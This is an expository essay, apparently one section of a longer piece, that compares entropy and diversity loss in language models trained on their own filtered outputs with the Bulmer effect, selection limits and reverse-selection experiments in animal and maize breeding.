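The researchers also tested more varied demonstrations, using models trained with the variety bonus to build several increasingly diverse sets. The self-distilled models still did well on ordinary networks, but their semantic diversity stayed low with every set. This may be because, under the formula, the student trains only on its own answers, and a demonstration only changes the probabilities that the teacher assigns to them. If the student rarely tries the fruit route, the teacher has few chances to reinforce it. The teacher also shares the student's preferences, because it is a copy of the student.

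### How the choice of divergence controls entropy

A divergence measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's, and distillation tries to reduce it. The two basic choices are

forward KL = Σ p_T log(p_T / p_S)

reverse KL = Σ p_S log(p_S / p_T)

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token. Forward KL becomes very large if the student almost never produces something that the teacher often does, so it pushes the student to cover all of the teacher's options. Reverse KL penalizes the student for producing what the teacher rarely would, and the student can satisfy it by settling on one favorite.

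*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that a student trained to convergence with forward KL has an average entropy equal to the teacher's plus any remaining divergence, so it is never less uncertain than its teacher. Ordinary training on text is a special case in which the source of the text is the teacher. In the OLMo 2 models, entropy closely matched training loss, as the proof predicts. Fine-tuning still lowered entropy, because the fine-tuning texts were less varied than the original training texts.

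Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same training loss, so this result should apply here too. If so, the entropy lost in each round comes from what the sampler and filter left in the data, not from a bias in the loss toward a single answer. But a small set of kept answers may contain only one continuation in most contexts, and a student that memorizes the set can still end up with very low entropy.

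The researchers also distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of which teacher they used or whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. The source of the text had only a third to a half as much effect as the direction of KL. Student-generated text slightly raised entropy, which counts against the idea that training on a model's own outputs always narrows it.

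In self-distillation, the teacher soon loses any entropy that the student loses. When Zucchet and Linderman self-distilled a version of Olmo 3 on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL and also when the teacher was always the latest student. A frozen or slowly updated teacher prevented the collapse, as did the method's default, an even mixture of forward and reverse KL. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used the method's published configuration, which may explain why their self-distilled models had fairly high token entropy on science questions. Even so, those models did not keep their ability to solve more problems when given more attempts.

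### The entropy law and its limits

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple law to reinforcement learning runs:

R = −a·e^H + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, and it equals 2 when the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under the law, accuracy rises linearly as this number falls toward 1, and it reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, for example, a model scores 27% at an entropy of 0.6 and 56% at an entropy of 0.1, and its ceiling is 60%.

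The researchers trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, with nothing in the training objective to keep entropy from falling. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, 94% of the loss and 93% of the gain had occurred. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

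The cause they propose is a covariance. In each step, entropy changes by approximately

−η · Cov( log π(y), π(y)·A(y) )

where η is the learning rate, π(y) is the probability of answer y and A(y) is its advantage. Entropy falls when the answers that are already common also score above average, as they usually do in a competent model. It rises when a rare answer scores well. In a test run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and followed the fall in entropy closely.

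The close fit does not show that a model must lose entropy to improve. In these runs accuracy rises and levels off while entropy falls and levels off, and almost any two quantities that behave this way will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, since other groups have seen different entropy patterns with different models and data. They also found that restricting how much the tokens with the highest covariance contribute to updates kept entropy up and improved accuracy, so the ceiling applies to training that does nothing to protect entropy.

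Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. They also tried training the model only on answers with above-average rewards, or only on those with below-average rewards. The table gives scores in percent. "Other tasks" are programming and instruction following, which the training did not cover.

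| Training | Final entropy | Math, average accuracy | Math, pass@64 | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| GRPO with entropy held up | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Above-average answers only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| Below-average answers only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

Keeping entropy high did not reduce accuracy, even though the final entropy was about 17 times as high as with plain GRPO. This contradicts the law if it is read as applying generally. The law also implies that accuracy should rise as entropy falls on every benchmark. A programming benchmark fit this, with a correlation of −0.89 between entropy and average accuracy, but the correlation was +0.42 on one mathematics competition and +0.63 on instruction following.

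Training only on above-average answers gave the lowest entropy in the table, and math pass@64 ended slightly below the untrained model's. Jin and colleagues did not test rejection sampling, but it also trains a model only on the answers it keeps, so it may narrow the model more than GRPO does at a similar accuracy.

The results also show narrowing outside the trained subject. With plain GRPO, average accuracy on instruction following rose from 22.7% to 29.8%, while pass@64, the share of instructions the model followed at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 80.5% to 70.4%. Higher entropy did not prevent this, and the model with the highest entropy lost the most on other tasks.

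GRPO also made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and shrank the difference in confidence between them. This overconfidence grew as entropy fell. It could matter to a developer who later wants the model to admit doubt, because the model's probabilities would be less useful for judging when doubt is justified.

### Studies with several rounds

The experiments by Nicolicioiu, Zhao, Wang, Zucchet, Cui, Jin and their colleagues each follow a model through a single training run, not through successive rounds of training on its own filtered outputs.

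In *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Han (2026) trained each of two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on its own answers to school mathematics problems in four separate rounds. These models fill in blanks across a passage, several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. Under the usual decoding rule, which fills in the most confident tokens first, answers grew more alike from round to round, and accuracy fell unless Han filtered the answers. In a simplified case, Han proves that this rule never makes the most likely token less likely and never raises entropy. The decoding rule thus favors tokens the model is already confident in, even without a filter.

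When the models filled in blanks in random order, the marker that ends an answer moved earlier, from an average position of 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream, while text continued after it. In LLaDA this happened even when Han kept only correct answers, and making half of the training data real did not stop it.

In their 30-round experiment, Falahati and colleagues also measured how varied a language model's wording was. A six-generation filtering experiment is more directly relevant to later safety selection.

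Repeated rounds can still bring large gains. In the video game loop of Zhou and colleagues, the second round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the share of games that launched by more than three times as much as the first. Few games launched at the start, so the variance in whether a game launched had room to grow, and it rose from 0.08 to 0.24 over the three rounds. The launch rate doesn't measure whether the games became more alike.

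Li and Shi also repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, starting each round from the improved voice assistant. Overall correctness on spoken tasks rose, but the assistant got worse at questions that require several lookups in a row. These questions need longer answers, and the filter favored shorter ones.

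## The Bulmer effect and its counterpart in a model lineage

A lineage that refits a normal curve to its top 10% can never advance more than 2.98 initial standard deviations, because each round removes most of the remaining variance. Selection reduces the variance in a herd too, but mating restores part of it every generation, so herds do not stall as quickly. Tourrette and Martin (2024) point out in *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain* that modern breeding programs have made nearly steady progress in various animals and crops.

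### Many genes of tiny effect

The standard explanation starts from the infinitesimal model, which the statistician R. A. Fisher formulated in 1918. In this model, a trait such as milk yield is the sum of tiny contributions from very many genes, plus environmental effects. Selection can then change the trait's average a great deal while barely changing how common any single gene variant is.

Suppose 10,000 genes affect a trait equally, and each gene has a favorable and an unfavorable version that are equally common. For simplicity, let each animal carry one copy of each gene. The number of favorable versions per animal then averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The top 10% of animals average about 88 more than the herd mean, or 1.755 standard deviations. Spread over 10,000 genes, that gain raises the frequency of each favorable version only from 50% to 50.9%, and each gene's own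 variance falls by about 0.03%.

The variance of the total can still fall sharply, because it also depends on which versions of the genes occur together. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* (Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two genes. The versions A and B each add 1 to the trait, and a and b add nothing. The four types ab, aB, Ab and AB are equally common and have values of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The total has a variance of 0.5, of which each gene contributes 0.25.

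Suppose a breeder discards every ab individual, a blunter rule than the graded one that Misztal and colleagues use. Three types remain in equal numbers. All the remaining a individuals have B, but only half of the A individuals do, so a high value at one gene tends to go with a low value at the other. This happens even though AB is the best type, because an individual with a low value at one gene survives only if it has a high value at the other.

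The two genes' own variances now add up to 0.44, only slightly less than before. The covariance between them is −0.11 and counts twice, so the variance of the total is 0.22. Most of the drop in variance therefore comes from the association between the genes, and would reverse if something broke that association.

With more genes, nearly all of the loss is of this kind. *Fisher's infinitesimal model* (Turelli, 2017) explains that selection on each gene weakens as the number of genes, n, increases, but there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of genes, so the combined effect of the pairs doesn't vanish. Tourrette and Martin analyze an extreme case in which the breeder keeps only individuals with the same high total, so the variance of the total is zero. Yet if 1,000 genes affect the trait, each still has 99.9% of its original variance, because the selected individuals reach the same total with different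 sets of genes. One round of mating without linkage brings the variance of the total back to half its original value.

### Bulmer's recursion

M. G. Bulmer, a biomathematician at Oxford, described this temporary loss of variance in 1971, and geneticists now call it the Bulmer effect. Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, restated the result and extended it to genes on the same chromosome. For genes that pass on independently, it can be written as

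V_next = ½(1 − kh²)V + ½V₀

V is the genetic variance in the current generation before selection, and V_next is the genetic variance in the next generation. V₀ is what the genetic variance would be without associations between genes. Heritability, h², is again the fraction of the trait's variance that is genetic, and k is the fraction of the trait's variance that selection removes among the parents. If the trait is normally distributed and selection keeps only individuals more than x standard deviations above the mean, k equals i(i − x), where i is the selection intensity. Keeping the top 10% makes k about 0.83. *Response to genomic selection* gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the usual range for k.

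The first half of the formula is the variance between families. Selection leaves a genetic variance of (1 − kh²)V among the parents. A calf's expected genetic value is the average of its two parents' values, and averaging two independent values halves the variance.

The second half, ½V₀, is the variance within families. Full siblings differ because each receives a random half of each parent's genes. *The infinitesimal model* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2017) defines the model as one in which siblings' genetic values follow a normal curve around their parents' average, with a variance that does not depend on the parents' traits. Two exceptional parents therefore have offspring as varied as those of two ordinary ones.

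Suppose h² = 1, V₀ = 1 and the breeder keeps the top 10% every generation. The variance falls to 0.58 in the first generation and 0.55 in the second, then stays there. The first two generations gain about 3.10 of the original standard deviations, more than the 2.98 at which the refitting lineage stops. Each later generation adds about 1.30.

If the breeder then chooses parents at random, k becomes zero and the variance closes half of its remaining gap to V₀ each generation. It recovers to 0.77, then 0.89, then 0.94. The trait's average stays at the level it reached under selection.

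The effect is smaller when heritability is lower. If half of the trait's variance is genetic at the start and the breeder keeps the top 20%, Bulmer's equations predict an eventual loss of about a quarter of the genetic variance. The response per generation then falls by about a fifth.

The recursion assumes that genetic values are normally distributed across the population. Turelli notes that this isn't strictly true under truncation selection, however many genes there are. The resulting errors are small even under intense selection with only a moderate number of genes, so breeders can still use the recursion.

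Real herds lose variance this way. In *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020) estimated that females of a dairy sheep breed in the French Pyrenees had lost about 13% of their genetic variance for milk yield. The Bulmer effect accounted for 10 percentage points and chance losses in a limited population for the other 3. In the simulated breeding programs of *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, genetic variance fell by more than 20% in the first three generations, mainly because of the Bulmer effect. After 50 generations, selection based on DNA had left less than 20% of the original variance in most cases. By then the variance of the genes themselves had also fallen, and reshuffling can't restore it.

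The associations also slow this permanent loss. In *The effect of long-range linkage disequilibrium on allele-frequency dynamics under stabilizing selection*, Negm and Veller (2026) studied selection that favors intermediate values of a trait. A gene version that raises the trait comes to occur alongside versions that lower it, which partly cancel its effect. Selection on it is therefore weaker, and its frequency changes more slowly than it would if the genes were independent.

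### Linkage and the speed of recovery

Mating breaks up associations only as fast as it reshuffles genes. Genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so half of any association between them disappears each generation. Genes close together on one chromosome are usually inherited together (linkage). Two such genes separate only when the paired chromosomes swap segments at a point between them (crossing-over). If two genes separate 1% of the time, their association takes about 69 generations to halve.

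Bulmer showed that the total loss of variance depends on the harmonic mean of these separation rates over all pairs of genes. Closely linked pairs greatly lower this average. Bulmer calculated that selection that keeps the middle 50% of the population would reduce genetic variance from 50 to about 37 in a species with many chromosomes. In fruit flies, which have few chromosomes and no crossing-over in males, it might fall to about 20.

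Without linkage, the variance can't fall below half of V₀, because the within-family term alone supplies that much, but with linkage it can. *Effect of manipulating recombination rates on response to selection* reports that genetic variance in simulated livestock fell to 47% of V₀ after 32 generations of selection and to 31% after 72, with V₀ recalculated for the gene frequencies at each point.

Linkage also changes the long-run prediction. Earlier theorists assumed it would lower the steady gain per generation but not end it. Tourrette and Martin placed infinitely many genes along a continuous chromosome and found that the variance keeps declining toward zero, roughly as 1/log(g), where g is the number of generations. Their fitted curve gives about 13% of the original variance after 1,000 generations. The gain per generation therefore approaches zero, but so slowly that the total gain has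 no upper limit. The result relies on a normal approximation and a simplified form of crossing-over.

McPhee and Robertson (1970), in *The effect of suppressing crossing-over on the response to selection*, tested the effect of linkage in living fruit flies. They selected for more or fewer bristles on the side of the body, choosing the 10 most extreme of 25 flies of each sex every generation for 17 to 20 generations. In half of the lines, the females carried chromosomes with inverted segments, which almost entirely prevented crossing-over on the two largest pairs of non-sex chromosomes. Both sets of lines responded about equally at first, when selection was acting on variation already visible in the flies. By the end, the lines without normal crossing-over had advanced 28% less than the normal lines when selected for more bristles and 22% less when selected for fewer. The 28% figure may be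 too low, because some of the normal lines were probably still responding to selection when the experiment stopped.

### What happens without mating

Suppose instead that each offspring is a copy of one parent. There is no averaging of two parents to halve the variance between families, and no random half of each parent's genes to make siblings differ. With h² = 1, the recursion becomes

V_next = (1 − k)V

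This describes the student that refits a normal curve to the kept outputs. After three rounds of keeping the top 10%, that student has only 0.5% of its original variance left. If selection then stops, k is zero and V_next = V, so the variance stays at 0.5%. A student that copies the kept outputs exactly doesn't regain lost variance either.

A fall in variance is therefore not evidence of a Bulmer effect in a model lineage, because the equations predict a fall both with and without mating. The two predictions differ once selection stops.

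Some animals, such as water fleas and certain hydras, alternate between the two cases, reproducing asexually for much of the year and sexually for the rest. According to *Seasonal variation of genotypes and reproductive plasticity*, selection among clones reduces the visible variation during the asexual season, and associations between genes hide part of what remains. In water fleas, sexually produced eggs then hatch at the start of the next growing season and increase genetic variation. A model lineage without any form of reshuffling would resemble a population that only reproduces asexually.

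A language model might also reshuffle its outputs through imperfect learning. Suppose a filter rejects answers that neither cite a source nor give an example. Every kept answer that lacks a source then has an example. A student model that learns this pattern exactly will never write an answer with neither feature, and the number of features per answer will have a variance of 0.22, as in the two-gene herd. A student that learns only how often each feature occurs will write an answer with neither about 11% of the time, and the variance will be 0.44.

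In this example, the student's failure to learn an association has the same effect as mating does in a herd. If the student lost half of the association each round, the lineage would recover variance just as a herd does when its genes are on different chromosomes. If it lost the whole association, the variance would return within the same round, leaving no hidden variance to recover later. Language models predict each token from the text before it, so they can learn such associations. How much of an association survives each round probably depends on the model, the amount of training and how far apart the two features are in the text.

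### Noise as a replacement for mating

Yoon and colleagues describe a lineage of image generators in which new noise, rather than mating, replenishes the variance. The trait's variance in each round, V_P, is the sum of an inherited part, V_G, and a noise part, σ_E². Truncation keeps a fraction c₂ of V_P, so c₂ is the same as 1 − k. The researchers assume that all of the variance among the selected pictures becomes inherited variance in the next round, to which the same amount of new noise is then added:

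V_P,next = c₂V_P + σ_E²

The variance stops changing when the noise added in a round equals the variance removed, which happens at

V_P = σ_E² / (1 − c₂)

The average then moves by the same amount every round:

c₁c₂σ_E / √(1 − c₂)

where c₁ is the selection intensity. If selection keeps the top 5%, c₁ is 2.06 and c₂ is 0.14. The variance settles at 1.16 times that of the noise, and the average rises by 0.31 of the noise's standard deviation per round.

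This model predicts no selection limit, because noise always provides new variation for selection to act on and nothing in the equations sets a maximum for the trait. Real pictures can contain only a limited amount of fine detail, so the prediction can hold only for a while.

The noise also differs from environmental effects in a herd, such as good feed, because noise that survives selection becomes inherited variance in the next round. The theory's variance calculation includes this inheritance, but its equation for the average multiplies the selected pictures' advantage by h² = V_G/V_P, as if the noise were not inherited.

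To compare the theory with actual pictures, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 1,000 pictures of Pokémon, generated one new picture per prompt, and used these as the next round's training data. They repeated this for six rounds at three guidance settings, restarting from the original model each time. Fine detail, measured as the strength of high-frequency components, rose at high guidance and fell at low guidance, and in each case a simulated average closely followed the measured one.

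The main text pairs high guidance with selecting the top 5%, medium guidance with selecting a middle group of 50%, and low guidance with selecting the bottom 30%. The appendix lists the cut-offs in the opposite order, and its middle case keeps 41%. The comparison covers only the averages and doesn't test the theory's prediction about variance, which matters most for the analogy with the Bulmer effect.

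At high guidance, variance in the simulation rises instead of falling. The simulation starts with an inherited standard deviation of 0.056 and a noise standard deviation of 0.25, so the noise variance is about 20 times the inherited variance. Under the simulation's equations, those values and a top-5% cut-off raise the total variance by about 9% and roughly triple the inherited variance.

Recall, another measure of diversity, dropped significantly in all of the experiments. It is the share of the original pictures' range that the generated ones still cover. Over the rounds, however, the numbers that the generator converts into pixels became more spread out at high guidance and more concentrated at low guidance. Because variation can rise by one measure while falling by another, a test for the Bulmer effect has to follow one named trait.

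### Testing for recovery

A developer could test a model lineage for a Bulmer effect by turning the filter off after several rounds, then continuing to sample and retrain while keeping the same number of outputs at random. The table shows what the three recursions predict when the variance starts at 1 and selection keeps the top 10% for three rounds. The last row assumes a noise variance of 0.1.

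| Type of lineage | Variance when selection stops | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating, no linkage | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Refitted curve, no noise | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Refitted curve, inherited noise | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A rise in variance is thus necessary for a Bulmer effect but not sufficient, because noise also raises variance. With mating, the rise slows as the variance approaches its original level and then stops. Inherited noise adds the same amount every round and would carry the variance past its original level in the ninth. Noise may also produce outputs unlike any that the first model wrote, including plain errors, whereas reshuffling recombines features that were already present.

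The test requires the developer to continue from the current weights and add no human-written data. If each round restarts from the original model, as in the main experiments of Yoon and colleagues, behaviors that the selected outputs no longer contain may return from the original weights. A trait average that moved back toward its starting point would suggest this was happening, because in a herd the average stays at its new level while the variance recovers. Yoon and colleagues kept guidance fixed through all six rounds of each chain, so their results don't show what happens when selection stops.

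*The effect of selection on genetic variability* (Bulmer, 1976) reports a simulation with 12 unlinked genes and randomly chosen parents. Chance associations between genes moved the genetic variance up and down by 8 or 9%, while the genes' own variance declined steadily, by about 5% in 20 generations. A rise of a few percent after selection stops could therefore be due to chance, and interpreting such a small change would require repeated runs.

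The result would matter to a developer who wants to correct a narrowed model by selecting for safer behavior. Two rounds of random selection beforehand would restore three-quarters of the lost variance in a trait if the lineage recovered like a herd without linkage, but none of it if the lineage behaved like the refitted curve without noise.

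## Selection limits and reverse selection in maize and fruit flies

The Bulmer effect only slows a population's response to selection, but many breeding experiments eventually reach a selection limit, where the trait's average stops changing. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers bred fruit flies to be resistant or sensitive to alcohol. After 25 generations, the resistant flies withstood exposure for about 18 minutes and the sensitive ones for about 3. Ten more generations of selection had almost no further effect.

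The simplest cause of a selection limit is that useful variation has run out. Each version of a gene has either spread to every individual (fixation) or disappeared, so selection can no longer change the trait. Under the entropy law, language models reach a similar limit when their entropy falls to zero.

Natural selection can also cancel out the breeder's selection. If the most extreme animals leave the fewest surviving offspring, the trait's average may stop changing while plenty of genetic variation remains. Such a trait tends to move back once the breeder stops selecting. Souto-Maior, Serrano Negron and Harbison (2020), in *Natural selection on sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that fruit flies bred for short sleep came to sleep more, and those bred for long sleep less, over 62 generations without artificial selection. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks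 selection experiment for longer limbs* suggests opposing natural selection as a possible reason why some lines of mice bred for running on wheels or building nests stopped responding to selection after 20 to 25 generations.

In other cases, variation remains but further selection doesn't raise the average. Suppose a gene has two versions, *A* and *a*. Animals with one copy of each score highest, and animals with two copies of *a* score lowest. The breeder keeps choosing animals with both versions, but when two of them mate, on average half of their offspring get two copies of the same version and score lower. The average stops rising, and both versions persist. A breeder who switched to keeping the lowest-scoring animals could still lower the average, because animals with two copies of *a*, when mated with each other, have only offspring with two copies of *a*.

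### Robertson's limit

Small populations also lose useful gene versions by chance. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how far selection can change a trait before chance removes all the variation. Lecture notes from 2024 by ICTS, a research center in India, derive his result in two ways.

Suppose that the first generation's response is R₁ and that each later response is proportional to the genetic variance that remains. Chance removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of that variance every generation. Ne is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose variation equally fast. The 2 reflects the two copies of each gene that every animal carries. The total response is then a geometric series:

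R_total = R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + (1 − 1/(2Ne))² + …] = 2Ne × R₁

The other derivation starts from single genes. Without selection, a gene version at frequency p has a probability p of becoming fixed. Weak selection of strength s in its favor raises this probability by about 2Ne·s·p(1 − p). With Ne = 46, s = 0.001 and p = 0.5, the probability rises from 50% to 52.3%. Adding up these small increases over all genes, weighted by their effects on the trait, again gives 2Ne × R₁.

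In the Longshanks experiment, researchers bred mice for longer shinbones, using only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. Ne was about 46, so the total response should be about 92 times the first generation's, and each generation should lose 1.1% of the variance. By generation 17, when the researchers analyzed the mice, the formula implies that 83% of the variance remained and that the mice had made 17% of their total response. They would need about 63 generations to reach half the total response.

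Robertson's result assumes that very many genes each have a small effect, that these effects add up, and that no new mutations arise. It also assumes selection on each gene is weak enough that chance, rather than selection, causes the loss of variance. When selection on single genes is strong, it fixes the useful versions sooner, and the total response falls short of 2Ne × R₁. Interactions between genes can raise the total, but usually only by a limited amount.

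Selection in a model lineage can be far too strong for the assumption of weak selection to hold. When a lineage keeps 1,000 outputs each round, chance removes a thousandth of the variance per round, and a limit based on chance alone would be 1,000 times the first round's gain. But the lineage that refits a normal curve to its top 10% stops at only 1.7 times its first round's gain.

### How mutation moves the limit

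New mutations add genetic variance every generation. For many traits and species, the amount added, V_m, is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the variance due to the environment, V_E. The genetic variance, V, stops falling when mutation adds as much as chance removes:

V_m = V/(2Ne), so V = 2Ne × V_m

With Ne = 46 and V_m at a thousandth of V_E, the genetic variance settles at 0.092 V_E. If it started equal to V_E, the response would fall to about 9% of its initial rate and then continue at that rate. Mutation thus replaces the limit with slow, steady progress until something else limits the trait. Larger populations keep more of the new variance, so they respond faster. The inherited noise in Yoon and colleagues' theory of image generators has a similar effect.

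In experiments, even populations that start without genetic variation respond to selection after a delay, according to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes flour beetles whose pupae grew steadily heavier over 130 generations of selection while their genetic variance declined only slightly, which new mutations explained best.

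### More than a century of selection on maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, analyzed 163 ears of a maize variety called Burr's White. They averaged 10.9% protein and 4.7% oil. He founded four lines, one each from the 24 ears with the most protein, the 24 with the most oil, the 12 with the least protein, and the 12 with the least oil. He and his successors have since grown each line separately, usually replanting from the most extreme fifth of the ears.

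The lines soon became inbred. Heller (2018), in *Phenotypic response to selection for protein in maize kernels*, recounts that by generation 17 every ear in a line descended on the mother's side from a single founding ear. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 by generation 70. This coefficient is the probability that a plant's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy. Under Robertson's assumptions, chance alone should have removed more than 80% of the original variance by generation 70.

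Selection nevertheless kept working for far longer than the breeders could have predicted. By generation 61, the high- and low-protein lines differed by almost 20 percentage points, and all four lines were outside the range of any unselected maize. The low lines made no progress after generation 76. The low-oil line had too little oil for the breeders' instruments to detect. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, the low-protein line had presumably reached the minimum protein that a viable seed needs. Seeds of both lines germinated poorly, a sign that natural selection was counteracting the breeders' selection. Both lines had still shown significant genetic variance at generation 65.

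By 2005 the high-oil line had completed 106 generations and the high-protein line 105, and Dudley concluded that neither had reached a limit. Their genetic variance did not differ significantly between generations 69 and 98. However, the high-oil line's realized heritability, the fraction of the selected parents' advantage that their offspring inherited, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88.

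Dudley considers four explanations for the long response:

- Many useful gene versions started out rare, at estimated average frequencies of about 20% for oil and 24% for protein. Like a rare behavior in a model, a rare gene version adds variance as it spreads, until its frequency passes 50%. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 genetic regions contributed to the difference between the oil lines, none of them more than 2% of it.
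- Genes interact, so a version that makes no difference in one genetic background can become useful once selection has changed the other genes.
- The breeders began applying nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, and the high-protein line's gain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points per generation. The extra nitrogen presumably let plants express gene versions for high protein that poorer soil had masked.
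- New mutations may have supplied variation. Walsh has argued that the results can't be explained without them, but Dudley objects that this argument leaves out interactions between genes.

### Reversing direction after 48 generations

In 1948 the breeders began selecting part of each line in the opposite direction while continuing the original selection in the rest. This is the closest biological test of whether later selection can correct the result of earlier selection. Woodworth and Leng's *Illinois chemical strains* reports the composition of the ears that started each branch, and Leng and Woodworth's *Illinois chemical strains* reports the first crop. The last column below is the difference between the two branches' offspring divided by the difference between their parents, a rough estimate of heritability.

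| Line | Parents, original / reverse direction | Offspring, original / reverse direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High protein | 21.20% / 16.63% | 19.14% / 18.20% | 0.21 |
| High oil | 14.61% / 11.79% | 14.25% / 13.45% | 0.28 |
| Low protein | 4.63% / 5.93% | 5.50% / 5.53% | 0.02 |
| Low oil | 0.54% / 1.03% | 1.04% / 1.10% | 0.12 |

The high lines responded immediately, while the low lines hardly changed. Stray pollen from other maize could have caused a sudden change in the high lines, but Leng and Woodworth found no sign of such pollination in the reversed high-protein plants. A single season's figures are unreliable, especially for the low lines, where the differences are a few hundredths of a percentage point.

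After 12 generations of reversed selection, the protein content of ears from the reversed high-protein line no longer overlapped with that of ears from the line still selected upward. By generation 31 of reversal, the reversed line had about as little protein as the low-protein line, which breeders had selected downward since 1896, even though the reversed line had first been selected upward for 48 generations. It then stayed at about that level for another 32 generations, with little variance left.

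The reversed low-protein line rose more slowly, but after 66 generations it was still gaining 0.18 percentage points of protein a year, as fast as the original high-protein line had gained between 1896 and 1977. The reversed oil lines also continued to respond to selection. The breeders switched one reversed high-oil line back to selection for high oil after seven generations, and its oil content was still rising decades later.

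Reverse selection thus changed the high lines faster than the low lines. Part of this difference may be an effect of scale, because ears varied by more percentage points in the high lines than in the low lines.

### A line that stopped with its variance intact

Heller followed the high-protein line to generation 116, in 2017, when it averaged around 30% protein. Average protein showed no upward trend from 1978 to 2017, but its variance had not fallen. The 2013 and 2014 crops had the third- and seventh-highest variance of the 116.

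It is unclear when the high-protein line stopped responding to selection, because the breeders changed their measuring equipment several times. In 2015, Heller grew stored seed from different years side by side. Plants from 1964 seed averaged 22.2% protein and those from 2001 seed averaged 29.2%, so protein must have risen during at least part of that period. Dudley also reported gains in the line up to generation 100.

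The remaining variance might have come only from differences in soil and weather, in which case selection in either direction would fail. The breeders tested this by starting two new reverse lines from generation 100. Protein fell by 1.28 percentage points per generation in one and by 0.68 in the other. Over the same years, protein also fell in the line still under upward selection, by 0.29 points per generation, perhaps because growing conditions were worse.

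The faster reversal is doubtful evidence. Genetic markers suggest that the faster line may have accidentally crossed with the older reversed line, and the breeders grew it in nitrogen-poor soil for its first three years. The slower line is more reliable. Its protein fell 0.39 points per generation faster than that of the line under upward selection. In the 2015 trial, the slower line averaged 24.8% protein and the upward line 26.8%. This difference was significant in a direct comparison but fell just short of significance after correcting for comparisons between every pair of lines. The slower line's protein continued to fall after 2015.

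A population that has stopped responding to selection in one direction may therefore still respond in the other. The breeder's equation doesn't predict this, because it gives equal responses to equal selection up and down. One possible explanation is that the highest-protein ears carry two different versions of some genes, a combination that doesn't breed true. This would fit Heller's observation that inbreeding moved plants away from the extremes. Kernels may also have a physical maximum for protein, which would block only upward progress.

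Breeders who began selecting the low-protein line for higher protein at generation 48 eventually got 17.6% protein from it. A later reversal failed. Breeders started it when they ended the low-protein line after 93 generations, which had included decades with very little variation and no progress. Protein did not rise over 16 generations of upward selection. It jumped in the 17th, but Heller attributes the jump to mislabeled seed or the wrong pollen and restarted the line from older seed. The extra 45 generations of downward selection may have used up the variation that the earlier recovery depended on, although breeders reversed only one line at each point.

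### Returning fruit flies to their old environment

*Variation in the reversibility of evolution* (Teotónio and Rose, 2000) tested reversal by natural selection, without researchers choosing the parents. The experiment used 25 populations descended from fruit flies caught in the wild in 1975. For 100 generations or more, the populations had lived under conditions that favored surviving starvation or reproducing at a particular age. The researchers then returned them all to the ancestral laboratory conditions for 50 generations.

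Wells (2000) reports in *History matters* that some traits returned fully to their ancestral values, some did not change significantly, and others moved back quickly at first and then stalled partway. The outcome depended on both the trait and the population's history.

Teotónio and Rose also tested hybrid populations to find out whether a lack of genetic variation had caused the failures. Crossing two populations combines their gene versions, so hybrids should revert further if missing versions are the obstacle, but these hybrids did not. This is good evidence that low variation wasn't the main problem, although the hybrids would still have lacked any gene version that both parent populations had lost.

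In *Experimental evolution reveals natural selection on standing genetic variation* (2009), Teotónio, Chelo and colleagues tracked genetic markers on one chromosome through 50 generations of reversal and found no general loss of genetic diversity. The flies became as well adapted to the old environment as their ancestors had been, but the frequencies of their gene versions returned only about halfway on average. In *Reverse evolution in real-time* (2009), Teotónio explains that reversal seems to stop once the flies are adapted to the ancestral environment, even if they still differ from their ancestors.

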